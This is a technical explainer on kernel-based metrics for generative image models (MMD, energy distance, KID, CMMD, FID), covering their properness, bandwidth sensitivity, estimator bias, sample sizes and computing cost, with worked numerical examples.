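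Suppose a second reference distribution contains cats, dogs and cars in equal shares. Two images drawn from it at random are the same type with probability 1/3, and they are a cat and a dog with probability 2/9, so their average similarity is 1/3 + 2/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.444. A generator that matches this distribution perfectly has an expected score of −0.444, while generator A, measured against the cats and dogs, has −0.5. Because lower scores are better, comparing the two across reference distributions would favor A, which never makes a dog, over the perfect generator.

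Unlike the kernel score, squared MMD is zero for a perfect generator whatever the reference set. Computing squared MMD from the score requires one extra number per reference set, the average similarity between pairs of real images.

The expected values of other proper scores also split into an entropy and a divergence. Waghmare and Ziegel define the entropy as the expected score of the true distribution, and the divergence as the amount by which another forecast's expected score exceeds the entropy. For the logarithmic score, these are Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike squared MMD, the Kullback–Leibler divergence changes if the two distributions swap roles. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper scores with a symmetric divergence, apart from versions that add a function of y.

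### Familiar scores in the family

The Brier score is a kernel score with the strictest possible kernel, which gives 1 for two items of the same type and 0 for everything else. For a forecast with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average similarity within the forecast is the sum of the squared probabilities, and

$$S(P, y) = \sum_i p_i^2 - 2p_y$$

Adding 1 gives the Brier score for several classes, which is the sum of squared differences between the forecast and the outcome. With two classes, it is twice the (p − y)² of the rain example. Under this kernel, the squared MMD is 0.5 for A and 0.125 for B. The value for A has doubled from 0.25 because cats and dogs are no longer treated as partly similar.

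The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for outcomes that are numbers. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, it is the most popular score for such outcomes in meteorology. It uses distances instead of similarities:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P, y) = \mathbb{E}\,|x - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|x - x'|$$

Suppose a forecast gives 20 and 22 degrees a probability of one half each, and the thermometer reads 21. The average distance from the forecast to the outcome is 1. Two independent draws from the forecast are 2 degrees apart half the time and equal otherwise, so the average distance between them is also 1. The CRPS subtracts half of the second average from the first, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When a forecast puts all its probability on one temperature, the CRPS is its error in degrees. If the thermometer reads 22, a forecast of 21 scores 1 and a forecast of 10 scores 12.

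The energy score applies the same formula to vectors, replacing |x − y| with the length ‖x − y‖. It has no bandwidth. Doubling every feature doubles the score, whereas doubling them with a Gaussian kernel would change which images count as similar.

### Energy distance

The CRPS and the energy score look different from the kernel score because a distance isn't a positive definite kernel. A small change turns one into the other. Choose any fixed point z and define

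$$k(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - z \rVert + \lVert y - z \rVert - \lVert x - y \rVert\right)$$

For positive numbers and z = 0, the distance-induced kernel is the smaller of the two numbers, so k(2, 5) = ½(2 + 5 − 3) = 2. The squared RKHS distance between 2 and 5 is 2 + 5 − 2 × 2 = 3, which equals the ordinary distance between them.

With this kernel and z = 0, the kernel score equals the energy score minus ‖y‖. In the temperature example, the average similarity between two draws from the forecast is 20.5, and so is the average similarity between a draw and the outcome. The kernel score is therefore 20.5 − 2 × 20.5 = −20.5, which matches the CRPS minus 21, or 0.5 − 21.

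The matching distance between distributions is the energy distance, which statisticians developed for the two-sample problem separately from MMD:

$$D(P, Q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - y \rVert - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - y' \rVert$$

For some years, researchers suspected that the energy distance and MMD were linked but couldn't say exactly how. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, showed that the energy distance is a squared MMD with the distance-induced kernel. If that kernel includes the factor ½, the energy distance D is twice the squared MMD. The point z cancels out, so any choice of z works.

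The result holds for any measure of distance ρ of negative type, meaning that the sum of cᵢcⱼρ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never positive when the weights cᵢ add up to zero. Euclidean distance qualifies, and so does Euclidean distance raised to any power between 0 and 2. At a power of 2, the energy distance compares only the means.

Conversely, the squared MMD of any kernel is half an energy distance, because the kernel's squared RKHS distance is of negative type. In the three-type example, this distance is 1 between a cat and a dog. It averages 0.5 between A's images and real ones, is always 0 between two of A's images, and averages 0.5 between two real images. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, twice A's squared MMD.

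### The Cramér GAN and the missing real image

Bellemare and colleagues used the energy distance to train image generators. Computing it on raw pixels gave poor results, so they first passed every image through a network h with 256 outputs. They trained h to make the energy distance between real and generated images large, and the generator to make it small. They called the method the Cramér GAN because the energy distance extends the Cramér distance to vectors.

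While the generator is learning, h stays fixed, so the real–real term E‖h(y) − h(y')‖ is a constant and one real image is enough. While h is learning, that term changes, and estimating it takes two independent real images. Bellemare and colleagues wanted to complete a face from its left half, and their data had only one right half for each left half. They assumed that h is close to 0 for real images and put the origin in place of the missing one. On average, their loss is

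$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - h(y) \rVert + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) \rVert - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(y) \rVert - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert$$

Bińkowski and colleagues found a simple case where this fails. Suppose h maps every generated image to the origin and every real image to a single point at distance t from it. The energy distance between the two mapped distributions is 2t, but the loss is t + 0 − t − 0 = 0, the same as for a perfect generator.

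The loss isn't a proper score for generators, because a wrong generator can get a lower loss than a perfect one. The terms E‖h(x) − h(y)‖ and E‖h(x)‖ add up to twice the average distance from the generated images to a mixture that is half real images and half copies of the origin. For a fixed h, the loss is therefore lowest when the generator matches this mixture. In the two-point case, a generator that puts half its images at the origin and half at the real point has a loss of t/2 + t/2 − t − t/2 = −t/2, while the perfect generator has a loss of 0.

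The method still worked fairly well. Bellemare and colleagues got more varied faces from it than from a Wasserstein GAN, whose completions hardly varied. One likely reason is that training h to increase L tends to pull the features of real images towards the origin, where the substitution does little harm. But when Bińkowski and colleagues trained the same networks on bedroom photographs, the full energy distance gave better results than the Cramér GAN. KID was 0.032 rather than 0.050 with a large h, and 0.109 rather than 0.132 with a small one.

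Leaving out the real–real term altogether would have been worse. If the generator is already perfect, the energy distance is zero for every h, so h has nothing left to learn. Without the real–real term, the remaining expression is E‖h(x) − h(x')‖, which h can increase indefinitely by scaling up its outputs. Bińkowski and colleagues describe a similar risk, in which the features of real images spread out without limit.

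Dropping the real–real term is safe only while the reference set, the features and the kernel all stay the same. This holds even when no model is being trained. Raising the similarity between cats and dogs from 0.5 to 0.9 improves A's expected score from −0.5 to −0.9. Half of that improvement comes from the real–real term, which rises from 0.75 to 0.95 and does not depend on A.

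## When does a distance of zero mean that the distributions are the same?

Identical distributions have identical mean embeddings, so a positive squared MMD means that the distributions differ. A squared MMD of zero means only that the mean embeddings are equal. To conclude that the images have the same distribution, we also need the embeddings to exist, the kernel to be characteristic, and the feature network to give different features to images that differ in ways we care about.

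### Existence

The mean embedding is an average of the functions k(x, ·), whose lengths in the RKHS are √k(x, x). It exists if these lengths have a finite average, and Steinwart and Ziegel state the identity under this condition. Every bounded kernel, including the Gaussian, satisfies this condition for every distribution.

KID's kernel is unbounded, and √k(x, x) grows like the cube of the length of x, so the squared MMD is defined only when the features have finite third moments. The heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has a finite variance but an infinite average of |x|³, so the FID formula would give a number while KID's squared MMD would be undefined. Inception features are bounded, so their third moments are always finite.

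### Characteristic kernels

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that a bounded kernel is characteristic exactly when its kernel score is strictly proper. If the kernel isn't characteristic, a wrong generator can have the same mean embedding as the real images, so its distance from them is zero, just as it would be for a perfect generator.

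Whether a kernel is characteristic depends on which outcomes are possible. If the only outcomes are rain and no rain, coded as 1 and 0, the linear kernel is characteristic, because the mean is the probability of rain, which determines the whole distribution. The kernel in the example with cats, dogs and cars is characteristic as long as the similarity between cats and dogs is below 1. If the similarity is exactly 1, the squared MMD between generator A, which makes only cats, and real images that are half dogs is zero. When features can take any value, no polynomial kernel is characteristic, because each one compares only finitely many moments.

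The Gaussian kernel is characteristic on feature vectors but not on images, because no kernel on the features can distinguish images that have the same features. CMMD's network takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so a generated image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is first shrunk to about a ninth of its pixels. Detail lost in the shrinking can't affect CMMD. How much the lost information matters to people depends on the network and has to be measured.

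### Matching the first three moments

KID expands into differences in the first three moments, with weights 3/d, 3/d² and 1/d³. Two distributions that first differ in the fourth moment are therefore at distance zero.

Suppose a single feature follows a standard normal distribution in the real images and is +1 or −1 with equal probability in the generated images. Both distributions have mean 0, second moment 1 and third moment 0. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is 3 for the normal distribution and 1 for the other. The table gives the average kernel values and the squared MMD for four kernels.

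| Kernel | Within real | Within generated | Across | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(xy + 1)^3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $(xy + 1)^4$ | 16 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.57735 | 0.56767 | 0.55070 | 0.044 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.000000007 |

FID is also zero here, since the means and standard deviations agree. Under the cubic kernel score, the two-valued generator has an expected score of 4 − 2 × 4 = −4, the same as a perfect generator.

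Raising the degree of the polynomial doesn't solve the problem, because distributions can still differ in higher moments. A feature that is 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each has the same first five moments as the standard normal distribution, so even a fifth-degree kernel gives a distance of zero. The Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives a squared distance of 0.011.

The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth, so its squared MMD is also positive at σ = 10, in the last row of the table, but it is about six million times smaller than at σ = 1. It would appear as 0.000 if it were multiplied by 1,000 and rounded to three decimals, as papers usually report CMMD.

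For a kernel that depends only on the difference x − y, the squared MMD compares the averages of waves such as cos(ωx) under the two distributions. It squares the differences between these averages and adds them up over all frequencies ω, with weights that depend on the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ. The kernel is characteristic because no frequency has a weight of zero, but with σ = 10, nearly all the weight is on frequencies below about 0.3.

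In the example, the average of cos(ωx) is e^(−ω²/2) under the normal distribution and cos ω under the two-valued one. At ω = 1, the averages are 0.607 and 0.540. At ω = 0.1, they are 0.995012 and 0.995004. At that low frequency, the wave is nearly flat between −1 and +1, so its average depends on little beyond the lowest moments.

### What CMMD's bandwidth does

CMMD's bandwidth of σ = 10 is very wide for CLIP vectors of length 1. In the expansion of CMMD for vectors of this length, differences in the mean vector have 2σ² times the weight of differences in second moments, so the ratio is 200 when σ = 10.

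This calculation relies on the vectors having length 1, and Jayasumana and colleagues state in their supplement that they normalise the CLIP vectors. A reimplementation that skips this step could weight the moments quite differently. For example, a bandwidth of 10 on vectors of length 10 acts exactly like a bandwidth of 1 on vectors of length 1. *cmmd-pytorch*, an unofficial implementation, lists CMMDs between 0.512 and 1.140 for six text-to-image systems, far below the maximum of about 40 for vectors of length 1. If the difference between the average vectors accounts for nearly all of these values, the average generated and real vectors are roughly 0.2 to 0.34 apart.

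The supplement expands the Gaussian kernel into polynomials for exp(−‖x − y‖²), which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.71. The table compares this bandwidth with the published one and with σ = 1. The weights apply to the squared differences in each order of moment, before multiplication by the factor of 1,000.

| Bandwidth | Lowest possible similarity | First moments | Second moments | Third moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
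| 10 (CMMD) | 0.980 | 0.0099 | 0.00005 | 0.0000002 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.71 (supplement) | 0.018 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

At σ ≈ 0.71, the first and second moments have equal weights, and the third moment's weight is only somewhat smaller. The supplement's claim that the Gaussian kernel is richer than KID's cubic kernel is true in principle at any bandwidth, but at σ = 10 the extra richness has almost no effect on the value.

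An extreme example shows how much CMMD can miss. Let u and v be two CLIP vectors at right angles. Half of the real images have the vector u and half −u, while half of the generated images have v and half −v. No generated image is near a real one, but the average vector of each set is zero. CMMD is 0.1, less than half the 0.23 gap between the two versions of Muse that Jayasumana and colleagues compared. If all the real images had the vector u and all the generated ones v, CMMD would be 19.9. With σ = 1 and the same factor of 1,000, the two values would be 400 and 1,264.

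Comparing averages is less crude when the vectors have length 1, because the average then also determines the set's total variance, which equals 1 minus the squared length of the average. A generator that makes very similar images therefore has a longer average vector than a varied one. Suppose cats and dogs correspond to two vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.5. Generator A's CMMD is then about 2.5, well above either Muse value, even though CMMD does little more than compare averages. It mostly misses how the images are arranged around a given average, such as whether they form two clusters or ten.

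Jayasumana and colleagues illustrate the advantage of MMD over FID with points in a plane. They compare a round reference Gaussian with a mixture of four Gaussians that move outwards and become narrower, so that the mixture's overall mean and covariance never change. The Fréchet distance stays at zero, while the reported MMD rises from 0 to 244.9. KID's kernel would also give zero, because the mixture is symmetric about the origin and so all its third moments are zero.

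This is good evidence for the Gaussian kernel but rather weak evidence for CMMD. Without the factor of 1,000, the last value is a squared MMD of 0.245. For distributions of this shape, the squared MMD can be that large only if the reference Gaussian's standard deviation is at least about seven times the bandwidth. In CMMD, no two embeddings are farther apart than a fifth of the bandwidth.

Jayasumana and colleagues observed that the bandwidth hardly mattered, which is consistent with how CMMD behaves at wide bandwidths. Going from σ = 10 to σ = 5 would make every CMMD about four times larger and leave most rankings unchanged. Going from σ = 10 to σ = 0.5 could change more of them, because the second moments would then have twice the weight of the first moments.

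Other work has found that the choice matters. According to *APEX* (2026), which proposes a rival metric, one group of researchers criticises MMD as too sensitive to the kernel and its settings. Another group tested CLIP-based features on changes in the mix of classes and found MMD competitive only at suitable bandwidths. Both findings are compatible with what Jayasumana and colleagues observed if the bandwidths they tried were all wide.

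A common alternative is to set σ to the median distance between the vectors, but this bandwidth can be wide too. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured the squared MMD at the median bandwidth for fifteen pairs of music collections. It was always between 0.64 and 0.67 times the squared distance between the means divided by σ², so it in effect measured only the difference in means. Their statistical tests at this bandwidth also missed most changes in covariance that were as large as the shifts in the mean that the tests always detected.

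*M3-Score* (2026), a metric for generated radiology images, averages five Gaussian kernels whose bandwidths are scaled to the median. Its squared MMD is therefore the average of the five kernels' squared MMDs. Steinwart and Ziegel show that a sum of bounded kernels is characteristic if any one of them is, so adding a narrow kernel to a wide one cannot remove this property.

### Noise images with a better FID than photographs

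*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) tests whether sets of images can produce different distributions with matching moments, first on image features and then on pixels.

Unless all of a distribution's images have the same features, there is a different distribution with the same feature mean and covariance, so the FID between them is zero. If the original distribution isn't Gaussian, the Gaussian with that mean and covariance is an example. If it is Gaussian, Chen replaces it with a random +1 or −1 along each of its main axes, scaled to the right variance. This extends the two-valued example to many dimensions. It also has the same third moments as the Gaussian, so the KID is zero too.

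In the first experiment, Chen built artificial feature vectors that form two clusters and adjusted them so that their mean and covariance exactly equalled those of the features of 2,500 real images. In the second, Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and changed the pixels by gradient descent until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of real ImageNet photographs. There was plenty of freedom to do this, because the images contain about 6.3 million adjustable pixel values and the mean and covariance consist of about 2.1 million numbers. The resulting images still look like noise. The table compares both sets with held-out real images, which were not in the reference set.

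| Reference set | Compared with it | FID | KID × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | held-out real images | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | two-cluster features | 0.003 | −32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | held-out real images | 25.9 | −5.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | two-cluster features | 0.002 | −34 |
| ImageNet | held-out real images | 58.6 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet | optimised noise | 24.7 | −5.2 |

Lower is better for both metrics, so the artificial set scores better than the real images in every comparison. Repeating the noise experiment on CIFAR-10 gave an FID of 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real images. The real images have such high FIDs because the sets are small.

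KID estimates can fall slightly below zero, and all six values are tiny. Jayasumana and colleagues report KIDs of 0.0105 and 0.0080 for the two versions of Muse, or 1,050 and 800 on the table's scale. Optimised noise therefore gets a nearly perfect KID, although Chen matched only the first two moments and KID also compares the third.

The artificial sets have an advantage partly because Chen fitted them to the reference set, so they reproduce its sampling error, which a separate sample of real images would not. The fit also lowers the KID estimate, so the negative values could hide a small real difference in third moments.

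Another of Chen's comparisons shows the size of this effect. On CIFAR-10, feature vectors drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the reference had an FID of 1.16, against 2.52 for held-out real images. The fitted Gaussian also had a little under half the FID of real images on Tiny-ImageNet and with features from another network, DINO. We would expect a factor of about two when one of two equal sampling errors drops out. The advantage disappeared when Chen instead drew from a fixed two-cluster distribution with the right mean and covariance, without fitting it to the reference sample. FID was then 24.5 against 24.3 for real images with 2,000 images per set, and 2.00 against 1.99 with 25,000. So FID doesn't inherently favor generated samples with the right mean and covariance, but using more images won't help it distinguish them from real ones.

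An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce noise with the right moments by accident. The risk is greater for a generator trained or selected to get a low FID.

Milder mismatches are more relevant to ordinary generators. Chen also altered the features of real CIFAR-10 images in eight ways, each at increasing strength, and checked how often a metric gave the stronger alteration a worse value than the mild one. Each set had 200 images, with 128 feature values per image. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

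| Alteration | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the mean | 98% | 100% |
| Change in linear dependence between features | 100% | 100% |
| Features far from any real image | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of diversity | 27% | 64% |
| Nonlinear dependence, mean and covariance restored | 45% | 61% |
| Skewness, mean and covariance restored | 50% | 61% |
| Heavier or lighter tails, mean and covariance restored | 52% | 48% |
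| Several clusters, mean and covariance restored | 55% | 59% |

KID's kernel includes third moments, which skewness affects, but in the skewness row KID was right only 61% of the time with this few images. KID can miss a difference in a moment that its kernel includes if that moment's contribution is small next to the noise in the estimate.

In another test, Chen replaced up to half of a set of real feature vectors with slightly altered copies of real ones, then restored the mean and covariance. KID, FID and a score built from a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth showed almost no relationship with the share replaced, although Gaussian kernels are characteristic at any bandwidth. When Chen reduced the bandwidth to 0.175 times the median, the rank correlation between the score and the share replaced was between 0.84 and 0.98.

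### Distance zero and distance nearly zero

Even with a characteristic kernel and a sensible bandwidth, two distributions can have a small MMD and still differ greatly by another measure. Total variation is the largest gap between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions with values between −1 and 1. It reaches its maximum of 2 when the distributions have no outcomes in common. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that, for any characteristic kernel on an infinite set of possible outcomes, there are pairs of distributions with a total variation of 2 and an MMD as small as we like. They also prove that close to any distribution there are two others whose MMD is tiny compared with their total variation.

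Some of these pairs are harmless. If one generator always makes a certain picture and another always makes the same picture with one pixel slightly changed, their total variation is 2, but most people would want a metric to put them close together. Total variation is also useless for comparing finite sets of images directly, because a set of generated images and a set of photographs normally have no image in common, and the total variation between them is then 2 however good the generator is.

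The MMD can also be close to zero when the distributions differ in ways that may matter. Suppose the density of a feature has ripples in the generated images but not in the real ones. Making the ripples finer without changing their height leaves the total variation distance the same but shrinks the MMD, because the Gaussian kernel's weights fall off quickly with frequency. If the ripples repeat once per bandwidth, their weight is about 3 billionths of the weight at the lowest frequencies. A generator that crowds its output around many separate points could produce such ripples, and they would have almost no effect on the MMD if the bandwidth were wider than the gaps between those points.

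Steinwart and Ziegel cite a result of Sriperumbudur and colleagues for a class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, on closed and bounded sets such as the set of vectors of length 1. If the MMD between a sequence of generators and the real images shrinks to zero, the average of every continuous function of the features over the generated images approaches its average over the real images. The result gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to work out how small the CMMD must be to rule out a particular difference, such as a missing cluster.

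## How is the distance estimated, and how many images does it take?

Squared MMD and the kernel score are averages over whole distributions, but in practice we have only samples: m generated images x₁, …, x_m and n real ones y₁, …, y_n. The usual estimate replaces each average over a distribution with an average over pairs of images:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i, x_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i, y_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)}{mn}$$

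The subscript u stands for unbiased. The estimate from one sample can be too high or too low, but its average over all possible samples is the true squared MMD. Bińkowski and colleagues use this formula for KID, and Jayasumana and colleagues give it for CMMD.

The matching estimate of the kernel score for one real image y is

$$\widehat{S}(P, y) = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i, x_j)}{m(m-1)} - \frac{2\sum_i k(x_i, y)}{m}$$

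Suppose a generator produces three images, two cats and a dog. The three pairs have similarities 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.667. The images' average similarity to a real dog is also 0.667, so the score on that dog is 0.667 − 2 × 0.667 = −0.667. Averaged over the n real images, the score equals the MMD estimate minus the average similarity between real images. That last term is the same for all generators compared against the same reference set, so the averaged score and the MMD estimate rank them identically on every sample.

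### Why the sums skip self-pairs

The first term of squared MMD is the average similarity of two independent images. An image is not independent of itself, and with a Gaussian kernel its similarity to itself is always 1. A simpler estimate keeps the pairs that match an image with itself and divides by m² and n² instead. It equals the squared distance between the mean embeddings of the two samples, so it is never negative, but it is too high on average.

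To see by how much, look at the generated images. Of the m² pairs, m are self-pairs, which average E k(x, x), and the rest average ‖μ_P‖². Together they average

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\lVert \mu_P \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_P \rVert^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x) - \lVert \mu_P \rVert^2}{m}$$

The real images add a term of the same kind, so the biased estimate exceeds the true squared MMD on average by

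$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x) - \lVert \mu_P \rVert^2}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y) - \lVert \mu_Q \rVert^2}{n}$$

Each numerator is the average squared RKHS distance between an image and its distribution's mean embedding, so it measures how varied the images are. The formula applies the rule that the variance of a sample mean is the variance of one observation divided by the sample size.

Two real images and two generated images are the smallest sample that can illustrate both estimates. In this example, real images are half cats and half dogs, the similarity between a cat and a dog is 0.5, and the generator is perfect.

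| What the samples contain | Probability | Unbiased | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same animal four times | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| One cat and one dog in each set | 1/4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| One mixed set, one set of a single animal | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two cats in one set, two dogs in the other | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.25 |

When generated and real images have the same distribution, the true distance is 0. An unbiased estimate must average 0, so if it is sometimes positive, it must sometimes be negative. A negative KID is therefore a normal result for a very good generator. Rounding negative values up to zero would bring back a bias. Taking the square root would too, and a negative estimate has no real square root.

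### A bias that depends on the generator

The excess can affect rankings because it grows with the variety of a generator's images. In the running example, it includes the same real-image term for all three generators. The rest is 0 for generator A, which makes only cats, 0.25/m for the perfect generator and 0.5/m for generator B.

With few images, a wrong generator can therefore score better than a perfect one on the biased estimate. Suppose 70% of real images are cats and the rest are dogs. A generator whose share of cats is p has a squared MMD of (p − 0.7)², and the biased estimate adds an average excess of p(1 − p)/m for m generated images. With two generated images, the estimate averages 0.105 for the perfect generator and 0.085 for one that makes 90% cats (leaving out the real-image term in both). The generator with the lowest average makes 72% cats when m is ten and 70.02% when m is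 a thousand. Training on the biased estimate with small batches thus pushes a generator to make too many of whatever images are already common.

People still use the biased form for training, with some justification. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) trains with it because it can't go negative and its gradients typically vary less in small batches, then evaluates with the unbiased form. *SF-Flow* uses the biased form to keep a growing set of scientific images within a fixed distance of real ones. Because the upward bias shrinks as the set grows, a single limit on the estimate would be too strict at the start and too loose later. The method therefore sets a separate limit for each set size, calibrated on 500 images generated without constraints.

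The choice matters less for large samples. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) treats the biased form and two unbiased ones as nearly interchangeable in its setting, and *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025) found that the biased one sometimes does better in statistical tests. It is also possible to convert a published value. For a kernel such as the Gaussian, where every image has the same similarity k₀ to itself, an identity in *FastMMD* (2014) reduces for equal set sizes to

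$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u = \widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b - \frac{2k_0 - S_1 - S_2}{m - 1}$$

where S₁ and S₂ are the average similarities within each set, self-pairs included.

The CMMD paper gives the unbiased estimate, but the code Google released with it averages over whole kernel matrices, including self-pairs, and *cmmd-pytorch* is a port of that code. With CLIP vectors of length 1 and σ = 10, including self-pairs raises CMMD by at most 10/m + 10/n, which is only 0.0007 with 30,000 images in each set. With 100 images in each set, the increase could reach 0.2, nearly as large as the gap of 0.23 between the two versions of Muse. The library seqme, which uses the same bandwidth and scaling factor, requires users to choose between the two estimates.

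### FID's bias

FID has the same problem, with no equally simple fix. The standard estimate uses the means and covariances of the two samples, and errors in these mostly increase the result. Suppose FID is computed on one normally distributed feature, whose mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 in the real images are known exactly. A perfect generator has a true FID of 0, and one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9 has a true FID of 0.01. With ten images from each generator, the estimates average 0.155 for the perfect generator and 0.140 for the other, so the worse generator gets the better average score.

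Inception features make the problem much larger, because their covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIND* that a covariance estimated from 2,048 images or fewer doesn't have full rank, so it shows no variation in some directions.

Bińkowski and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the training and test sets of CIFAR-10. Both sets come from the same source, so a good metric should give a distance close to zero. KID was near zero even for small samples, but FID was still clearly above zero with 10,000 images. Chen's later comparisons of real images with real images are consistent with this. Increasing each set from 2,000 to 25,000 images, a factor of 12.5, divided the FID by 12.2, as expected if nearly all of the FID were a bias proportional to 1/n.

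Researchers usually compare generators at the same sample size, but this doesn't remove FID's bias, which differs between generators. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed two artificial distributions that FID ranked in the wrong order in all 100 trials with 50,000 samples, the number that papers often use. Because the error is so consistent, repeating the measurement would only make people more confident in the wrong ranking.

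They also proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. The idea is easiest to see with a feature that is 0 with probability 1 − α and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is √α, so its FID from a reference with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is

$$(\sqrt{\alpha} - 1)^2 = \alpha - 2\sqrt{\alpha} + 1$$

The average of any estimator that uses n images is a sum, over all possible samples, of the estimator's value times the sample's probability. Each probability is a product of n factors, each either α/2 or 1 − α, so the average is a polynomial in α. Because of its square root, the expression above does not equal any polynomial for every α, so no such estimator is unbiased for every α. Squared MMD is a quadratic polynomial in α, and two images from the generator are enough to estimate it without bias.

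In 2019, Chong and Forsyth proposed a partial correction for this bias, FID∞, which computes FID at several sample sizes and extrapolates to an infinite one. Jayasumana and colleagues report that it lowers the FID of the two Muse versions from 21.40 to 20.16 and from 18.42 to 17.19. The correction is almost the same for both, so bias doesn't explain FID's ranking of them.

### How quickly the error shrinks

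An unbiased estimate can still be far off on any given sample. Sutherland (2019), in *Unbiased estimators for the variance of MMD estimators*, gives the variance for m images in each set:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{4(m-2)\,\zeta_1 + 2\,\zeta_2}{m(m-1)}$$

The formula is for a version of the unbiased estimate that also leaves out the similarities k(xᵢ, yᵢ) between images with the same index. ζ₂ is the variance of the estimate when m = 2. ζ₁ has a useful interpretation in terms of the witness function μ_P − μ_Q: it is the variance of that function over generated images plus its variance over real ones. (Anyone who wants the fully expanded formulas should take them from the 2022 revision by Sutherland and Deka, which corrects a coefficient and allows sets of different sizes.)

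If the two distributions differ, the term with ζ₁ dominates for large m, so the typical error falls like 1/√m. If they are the same, the witness function is zero everywhere and ζ₁ is zero, so the error falls like 1/m. For generator B, whose squared MMD is 0.125, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.0125 with 1,000 images in each set and 0.0063 with 4,000. For the perfect generator, the corresponding values are 0.0007 and 0.0002. Muandet and colleagues note that the error approaches a normal distribution when the two distributions differ. When they are equal it doesn't, which matters for hypothesis tests.

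The number of images needed therefore depends on the size of the difference we want to detect. A thousand images are plenty to separate B from A, which are 0.125 apart. To separate B from a generator that scores 0.12, we would want a standard deviation of perhaps 0.0025, which takes 25,000 images.

The number of features doesn't appear in the variance formula, and the rates are the same for 2 features or 2,048. By contrast, Berthet and colleagues cite a classical result that the error in estimating the Wasserstein distance falls only like n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. Halving that error would take about 1,000 times as many images with 10 features, and would be impractical with 2,048. But even when the rate doesn't depend on the number of features, a small sample may not be enough, because the difference may be small compared with the noise, as the changes in skewness were in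 Chen's tests of KID.

All of this assumes independent images. Suppose someone generates ten nearly identical images for each of 100 prompts and treats them as 1,000 independent ones. About 0.9% of the pairs come from the same prompt, and their high similarities raise the "unbiased" estimate about as much as self-pairs would raise the biased one with 100 images. Near-duplicates in the reference set also raise the estimate.

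Text-to-image evaluation breaks independence in another way. Jayasumana and colleagues compare generated images with real ones that have the same captions, so xᵢ and yᵢ tend to be more alike than two random images, which lowers the estimate slightly. Leaving out the terms k(xᵢ, yᵢ), as in Sutherland's version, removes this bias exactly, provided that the captions are independent draws. With 30,000 captions the bias is negligible. Leaving out those terms also requires sets of equal size, and many reference sets are larger or smaller than the generated set. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends the theory to unequal sizes, so evaluators don't have to discard images.

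### Computing cost

With n images per set and d features, squared MMD takes on the order of n²d operations, since every pair of images needs an inner product. FID takes on the order of nd² for the covariances and d³ for the matrix square root. For n = 30,000 and d = 2,048, that is about 1.8 trillion operations for MMD and 0.13 trillion for FID, so FID appears to need about one-fourteenth as many.

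MMD was nevertheless faster when timed. On a TPUv4, one of Google's chips for machine learning, Jayasumana and colleagues measured 7,008 milliseconds for the Fréchet distance and 71 for MMD at these sizes. MMD consists of matrix multiplications, which such chips do in parallel, whereas the Fréchet distance requires a matrix square root, which is hard to parallelise.

Both times are small compared with the rest of an evaluation. In the same measurements, extracting features from 30,000 images takes about two seconds with either Inception-v3 or CLIP. Generating the images at one second each would take more than eight hours. The best way to shorten an evaluation is to reduce the number of images it needs.

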